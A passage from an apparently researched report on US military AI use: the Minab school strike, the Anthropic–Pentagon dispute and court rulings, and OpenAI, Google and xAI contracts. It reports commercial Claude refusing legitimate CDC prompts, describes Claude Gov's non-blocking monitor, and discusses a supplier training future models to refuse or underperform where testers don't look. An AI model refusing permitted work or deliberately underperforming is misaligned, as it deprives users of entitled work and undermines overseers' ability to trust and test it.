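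Suppose a list has 5,000 fixed targets, 20 of them wrongly labelled, and a program catches 90% of the errors but also wrongly flags 5% of the correct entries. It would flag 18 real errors and 249 correctly labelled targets. Analysts would then have 267 files to examine closely instead of 5,000, which a headquarters could manage in the months before a planned war.

The real error rates could be much higher. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy was below 30%. Those tests measured object recognition, which is a different task from comparing a building's label with a public map, so they provide little evidence of how well a map check would work.

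A bigger problem is that commanders bypassed the warnings they had. An alert that a record is old may appear on so many targets that officers learn to ignore it, but they would find it much harder to dismiss an alert that a public map shows a primary school at the target's coordinates. Connected data would probably have prevented this strike, but only if the alert had been that specific and nobody could have overridden it without looking at the evidence.

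### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

In late 2022, Congress had directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose work included updating the no-strike lists. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the center after he took charge in 2025, and the updating stopped. Wes Bryant, who led the center's work on civilian-harm assessments, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date.

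The cuts also reduced Central Command's civilian-casualty staff from ten people to one full-time employee before the war, according to Harici. That person could have checked at most a small share of the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day. A former Pentagon official called the Minab strike a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced an impeachment resolution against Hegseth that linked the cuts to the strike. Hegseth maintains that the United States takes every possible measure to prevent civilian casualties.

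The error predated the cuts. The record had been wrong since 2016 at the latest, and it stayed wrong while the centre was fully staffed. With the cuts, the Pentagon lost a group whose job was to look for protected buildings and who might have questioned the entry. It is impossible to know whether they would have reached this site among thousands.

### An investigation without a published report

In March the Pentagon opened a "15-6" investigation, a formal administrative inquiry, to find out how the mistake happened rather than whether the United States had made it, as Lonsdorf (2026) explained on NPR. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then kept the report. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls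 School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

In July, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military had also not completed its normal three-stage damage assessment. The first two stages, which ask basic questions such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, were complete within a week of the strike and pointed to US responsibility. In the third, usually the DIA's job, analysts examine all the relevant intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

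A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage, and that the delay since April reflected failures that went back years. Another of Cohen's sources said that both reviews could have run at once, and that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, so commanders still ordering strikes could not learn from them.

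About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon appears not to have published it by early December. By comparison, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

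### Who could have prevented it

The duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, so it applies much more directly to some of the people and companies involved in the Minab strike than to others.

The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 has the best defence, having recorded it seven years before anyone planned the attack. The remaining question is whether the analyst knew, or should have known, that the note would not reach the target database.

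The **DIA**, as owner of the database, had far more reason to expect trouble. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had reported long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. The DIA can point out that its software flagged old records, but that is a partial defense at best, because a warning about a record's age does not replace the correction its own side already had.

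**Palantir**, the software supplier, did not plan the attack, so the duty does not fall on it directly. Its responsibility depends on whether Maven showed the date of the record and the warning when it displayed the Minab site, which nobody has publicly established. If the platform left them out, the company and the officials who accepted the software share the blame. Palantir's share is small if officers saw the warning and proceeded anyway.

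**Anthropic**, the model supplier, was least able to know about the error. It could not see individual targets on a classified network, and training Claude to refuse would not have helped if the file described the building as a naval facility. A supplier can still test whether its model points out old or conflicting evidence when it summarises a file, but such testing could have mattered here only if someone used Claude on this file.

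The **reviewers** (targeting officers, image analysts and military lawyers) had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. It was feasible to look at a recent picture or search the internet, since the building was fixed and commercial satellites photograph the city. US doctrine tells targeting officers to consult all sources of intelligence and not simply accept a label assigned earlier. A lawyer who could not check the building personally could still have asked when someone last checked it.

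If CNN's sources are right, the **commanders** who approved the list carry the heaviest individual responsibility, because they knew the data was old and could have waited. In their defence, they faced thousands of records, and it was reasonable to update those on mobile missiles and direct threats to their own forces first. But they could have left the unchecked fixed sites off the first day's strikes, at the risk that the enemy would empty the base in the meantime. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

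Just Security argues that a war-crimes conviction would require proof that someone intended to attack a civilian building, and nothing suggests that anyone did. It considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because negligence is enough. The bypassed warnings would strengthen such a case, although they showed commanders only that the information was old, not that the building was a school. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, not to civilian officials or contractors.

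The state answers for its forces even if no court convicts an individual. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a government responsible for violating the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate and prosecute where appropriate. In its own military manual, the United States accepts a duty to investigate. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has called for an independent investigation instead of one run by the military that carried out the strike.

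## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on a military model

Anthropic could not see the files that US forces gave Claude to read, but its contract terms barred using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it shuts the supplier out of defence contracts. Hegseth made the finding under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

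### Claude Gov and its terms

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The fullest public account of the arrangement is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

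The commercial version of Claude has filters that can sometimes intervene in real time. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

The usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from the start, and for about two years the Pentagon did not treat those bans as a security problem. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

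Government lawyers later cited an earlier episode as a warning sign. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome. Still, Claude's training did get in the way of legitimate government work, though Anthropic had not adapted that model for the purpose.

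### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to early March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

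Amodei's reasons for the two limits differed. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He similarly worried that in surveillance the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could remove the objection about reliability but would strengthen the one about the law, because it could extract more from the same data.

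On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the Pentagon's position department-wide policy, so exempting Anthropic would now have meant making an exception to that policy. In his AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every departmental contract for AI services, in a section where he rejected "Utopian Idealism" in favour of "Hard-Nosed Realism".

The dispute worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a military operation on 3 January. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make its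 software stop working.

Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the task, about law and morality, or about something else. Michael thought the existing terms clearly permitted the use and identified no step that Anthropic took to stop it, so the public record shows only that the Pentagon objected to the executive's question.

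### From the ultimatum to the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

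Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and went beyond it, writing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The air campaign against Iran, in which the military reportedly used Claude, began the next morning.

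After the announcement, Michael finished a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Michael argued that the risk had grown in stages, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, became "increasingly hostile" through the press, and asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that the last phrase referred to a 4 December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but to an officer in the middle of an operation it would look like asking a supplier for permission.

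On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract, but they did not reach a deal.

Treasury, State, Homeland Security and other departments had already begun to cut off Claude. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood. The government later gave up much of what Hegseth had announced. Its lawyers conceded that no law let him bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal update from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department also gave assurances that contractors could use Claude for work that was not for the Pentagon, and that the designation did not even stop them from using it, under a general licence, to write software for a national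 security system.

### What Anthropic could see, change or stop

The evidence before the San Francisco court contradicted the warning in Michael's assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

| | Before delivery | After the Pentagon deployed the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See | Anthropic could study the model's training and test results | It could not read prompts or risk scores |
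| Change | It could retrain the model | It could not alter the model, only offer a new one for testing and approval |
| Stop | It could decline to supply the model | It could not shut the model down |

A deployed Claude model does not learn from its users or drift over time. Anthropic also cannot change it with a small update, as a maker of ordinary software would, and has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model on prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

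This description comes from Anthropic's own executives, and no outside expert checked it for the court. But the government had a strong incentive to contest it and did not. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in new versions. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

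The concern about new versions is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic could train the next Claude to perform badly, or to refuse, in situations that the Pentagon's testers did not think to try. Lin answered that the government had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and that the government controls when a new model goes into use. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. A rival's next version could have the same hidden flaw, so the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it trusted the company.

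The same facts also weaken Anthropic's limits. The usage policy for military work was purely contractual, and the company had no technical means to enforce it. If an officer had used Claude for a prohibited purpose on a classified network, Anthropic could have found out only from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press. After the Maduro operation, one of its executives apparently asked a contractor about Claude's use, and the Pentagon treated the question as a reason to distrust the company, which makes it harder for a supplier to check whether its limits are being followed.

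### The argument over supplier limits

The Pentagon's case begins with who has authority over the armed forces. Voters elect the president, Congress makes the laws, and military commanders answer to both, whereas nobody elected Amodei. An "any lawful use" clause does not permit unlawful acts, so Anthropic's extra limits could prevent only uses that Congress and the courts had not prohibited. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On that view, Anthropic was asking for a veto over things the government did not intend to do.

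Vague limits are also hard to apply in practice. Suppose an agent assigns interceptors to incoming drones faster than a crew could approve each shot, then proposes to fire on the crewed boat that launched them. Officers might disagree about whether this is lethal autonomous warfare, and they would have seconds to decide. If several suppliers each worded their limits differently, a headquarters might need a lawyer to work out which model could take part in which mission.

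Dependence makes this worse, because replacing a model takes months once it is part of a system such as Maven, and the supplier has most leverage when a gap would do the military most harm. Thayer (2026) is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

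Anthropic's case starts from the supplier's knowledge of its product's weaknesses. An engine maker may refuse to certify an engine for a certain altitude, and an air force would be wrong to take the refusal as an insult. Amodei wrote in January that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

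The law is also a weak substitute for such advice. It allows many uses for which a particular model is unfit, and legislators wrote much of it before the technology existed, as Amodei argued about surveillance. Parnell's assurance that the Pentagon wanted neither use supports both sides. If it was true, a clause excluding those uses would barely have restricted the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could also see little reason to let a company write the clause.

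Anthropic's strongest point is that the government was free to buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors, and OpenAI, Google and xAI have since made agreements with the Pentagon on other terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move off Claude. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing in Washington that the government can choose not to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs.

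The Pentagon had good reason not to build vital systems on a model whose terms it could not accept, and it could have declined to renew the contract without giving anyone a reason to sue. That justifies choosing another supplier, but it does not obviously justify telling every defence contractor that Anthropic is a danger to the country. The best argument for going further is that Anthropic was also a subcontractor for products the Pentagon buys from others, and declining to renew its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from them. Lin pointed out that Michael's assessment never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules have ways to deal with subcontractors.

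### The San Francisco ruling

Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled on the merits on 27 August. The case covered Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's post, and the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a defence procurement law. Anthropic won on most of its claims.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found proof of motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had tied the rise in risk to the company's conduct in the press in his assessment.

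The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had tolerated the two limits for years and no official had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms, because the government had said the company might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. That inference is open to doubt, since Hegseth had offered on 24 February not to punish Anthropic if it accepted the terms.

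She found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael kept negotiating after calling the company hostile. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. A government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but few governments would force a suspected saboteur to build their software.

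Lin also held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before it acted, because no emergency prevented this. In a reply, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that the company had access to deployed models. The Pentagon also broke its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. This assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth was also supposed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters to the committees discussed none.

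Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin found that five agencies had not taken final action against the company. She approved a permanent injunction against the rest of the measures. The Pentagon still does not have to use Claude, and Lin called the department "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier.

### The Washington ruling

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in section 4713 of title 41. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review such designations, so Lin could not rule on this one. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according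 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In the same order the judges asked whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that Lin's March order had largely depended on this factual question. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority focused on new versions of the models, which Anthropic shapes through training. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic had a hidden switch.

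Bot Mutiny reports that the majority also thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude to look for a milder remedy. The judges considered any mistake in skipping advance notice harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. They agreed that the constitution's free speech protections cover Anthropic's advocacy, but they thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

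The majority's case is weakest on notice. If the failure of a later challenge proves that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, an official who has already committed himself in public can nearly always skip the hearing. The majority's point about future versions is stronger, because a military buys a series of models over many years, and tests of today's version reveal little about how the supplier will train the next one.

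### Two definitions of "supply chain risk"

Much of the disagreement comes from a few words in the two laws.

| | Section 3252 (San Francisco) | Section 4713 (Washington) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last verb in the list of acts | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law targets covert, hostile acts | No, according to the majority |
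| Reason the court found for the designation | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Advance notice | Required | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Section 3252 is about adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into classified military networks, according to an analysis in the online journal Lawfare. Lin read it as a law about secret attacks and tampering, which are different from a company openly stating its conditions in a negotiation, however stubbornly.

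Section 4713 also lists sabotage and malicious functions, but it does not require the person to be an adversary, and the list ends with a broader verb. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

If Anthropic trained its next model to refuse to control a weapon and told the Pentagon before delivery, this would not be a supply chain risk under Lin's reading of section 3252, because nobody would have subverted anything in secret. It would be one under the majority's reading of section 4713, because Anthropic is a "person", training manipulates the product's design, and the refusal denies the Pentagon a function.

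Henderson would side with Anthropic even under the broader law. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

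The majority can fairly reply that Congress already had a law about adversaries when it wrote "any person" in 2018, and presumably chose different words for a reason. But those words define only who can pose a risk, and Congress could easily have wanted to cover a careless or corrupted American supplier without covering one that openly refuses a contract term. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points, and argues that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

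The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed on the constitutional questions, which don't depend on either definition. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had not. They differed partly because they reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which included insults and a ban on unrelated business, while the appeals court reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems. Still, both designations date from the same day and rest largely on Michael's assessment, so it is hard to see how speech could be the main reason for one and irrelevant to the other.

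### Where the cases stand

Both rulings apply for now. The Pentagon can use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its systems, including those contractors build for it. It cannot enforce the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's wider ban, and the agencies covered by Lin's ruling cannot carry out Trump's order.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported.

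The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts rarely grant such petitions, but they are more likely to do so when the decision was split and partly conflicts with another court's.

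On 2 April, the government appealed Lin's March injunction in the San Francisco case to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the August judgment.

### What the judges did not have to decide

Judge Lin decided how the government may treat a supplier that refuses and criticises it, and the D.C. Circuit decided how far Congress had allowed the Pentagon to exclude such a supplier. Neither court ruled on whether the Pentagon may lawfully use a language model to select and attack people without human approval, or to search through data about millions of Americans. They also did not have to determine whether Amodei was right that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous warfare, which is a question for testing.

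Under an "any lawful use" clause, whether the Pentagon can use a model for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans depends on rules outside the contract. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Surveillance law limits some collection and searching of Americans' data but leaves other uses open. Even if the Pentagon lost its dispute with Anthropic completely, it could still buy another company's model for both purposes, and winning would not make either purpose lawful.

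## GenAI.mil and the contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI

The Pentagon already had agreements with three of Anthropic's rivals when it excluded the company. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Actual payments may be far lower.

### How the Pentagon buys and admits a model

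The 2025 agreements paid for prototypes. The Pentagon usually buys prototypes through "other transactions", a form of contract that Congress exempted from most procurement rules to attract companies that avoid ordinary defence work. If the prototype succeeds, officials can often make a larger purchase without a new competition.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. Under the contracts, the Pentagon may give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for future AI use. Besides supplying software, the companies advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, run simulated scenarios with its staff and forecast the risks of their own next models.

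Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has a similar worry about industry's growing role in testing and oversight. Only the developers have seen their next models, so the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask them about the risks, but relying on their answers becomes a problem if nobody independent checks them.

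After signing an agreement, the Pentagon must still authorise the cloud system that runs the model before staff can use it. It authorises each system at an "Impact Level" that depends on how sensitive the data is. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data. Secret data requires Level 6 and a separate network. The authorisation process assesses how well a system protects data, not how accurate the model's answers are.

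### What staff do with GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's website for using commercial models on sensitive but unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Department of War promised more models for all its civilians, contractors and military personnel. Claude was going to be one of them until the department's dispute with Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, counted 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). GenAI.mil had recorded almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026). By late September, it had drawn more than 2 million in a single week (Graham, 2026).

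The earlier totals probably include many people who rarely used GenAI.mil. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* calls the 1.5 million "daily users", but the Department of War claimed only that over 1.6 million people had used the platform in its first six months and entered tens of millions of prompts. That is at most about 60 prompts per person, or two or three a week. The real rate was higher because many people joined partway through, but a daily user would normally enter several prompts a day. The September figure, about two thirds of the 3 million people with access, is better evidence of regular use.

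Most known uses are office work. Staff draft job descriptions and reports to Congress, fill in travel forms and prepare contracts. The Navy has made the platform mandatory for its users, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop. The Department of War says staff have cut many tasks from months to days. But in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, Rogelberg (2026) cautioned in June that the quality of the work was still unproven.

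Output quality matters more because the Pentagon has lost staff. In April, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said "some really, really good people" had left under a government resignation programme and presented GenAI.mil as a foundation for those who remained (DefenseScoop, 2026). If the person who used to write a report has left, there may be nobody in the office who can spot a mistake in the model's draft.

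ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Its release followed months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

Users disagree about how much the platform helps. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes one official who refuses to see any staff work that has not gone through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and says it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This official complains that GenAI.mil cannot connect to other software, cannot work inside an email inbox and does not allow agents.

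The last complaint seems to contradict the Pentagon's claim that staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, but the official and the Pentagon may mean different things by "agent". A saved set of instructions that drafts the same form every week is easy to build on a chat site. An agent that reads incoming mail, looks up a regulation and files the reply needs access to the systems that handle those tasks, which the official did not have.

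### The move off Claude

Until February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Replacing it was therefore a much bigger job than adding another chatbot to GenAI.mil. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved off Claude, including everything involving Maven or Palantir "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

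The move now appears to be complete. On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (published in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, confirmed this on CBS and said the change had not hampered operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026). It is less clear whether the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon and was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos in April, has also stopped.

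The Pentagon originally aimed to replace Claude by the end of August. It missed that target because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report. The whole replacement took about seven months.

Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He and Sankar have reasons to describe the change as painless, and neither has published test results. Speed is also a poor way to judge a model for targeting, because a fast model that misreads a report can do more harm than a slow one.

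### What the three companies agreed to

xAI accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems in February. OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Google followed in late April. The public knows their terms in very different detail.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | All lawful purposes | All lawful use | All lawful use |
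| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight, including for target selection | No further limit known |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | No further limit known |
| Supplier's safeguards | OpenAI says it controls them | Google helps to change them at the government's request | Unknown |
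| How the terms became public | Company excerpts and redacted contract papers | Leak to The Information | An official's confirmation to Axios |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language OpenAI published is narrower than the first two red lines. Its ban on using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, so the clause does not rule out the model directing an autonomous weapon that has passed the Pentagon's review.

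OpenAI also relies on a practical barrier by supplying the model only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, since a drone may lose its connection. Cloud-only supply keeps the model off the drone, but the software that produces Maven's target lists also runs in the cloud. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve could stay within OpenAI's terms.

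OpenAI's first wording on surveillance covered "private information", which left out personal data that the government buys from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March that also covers "commercially acquired" data. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

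The new clause still forbids only surveillance that is intentional or deliberate. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that this was a "get out of jail free card". If an analyst searched purchased phone location data for a foreign agent and the results included thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it never intended to monitor them.

Google's terms cover more than OpenAI's but are weaker. According to The Information's account, quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, the system "should not" serve for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Unlike OpenAI's published clause, this one explicitly includes target selection. But "should not" is usually weaker in a contract than "shall not", and Google has no right to veto lawful operational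 decisions. The wording could also be read as allowing mass surveillance if someone oversees it.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). In February, after an internal ethics review, Google did withdraw from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported.

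### Who controls the safeguards

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", meaning the model's trained refusals and the filters around it. It runs and can update the filters itself, and its security-cleared staff help watch for breaches. If this works as described, OpenAI can see and block far more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in the Minab strike.

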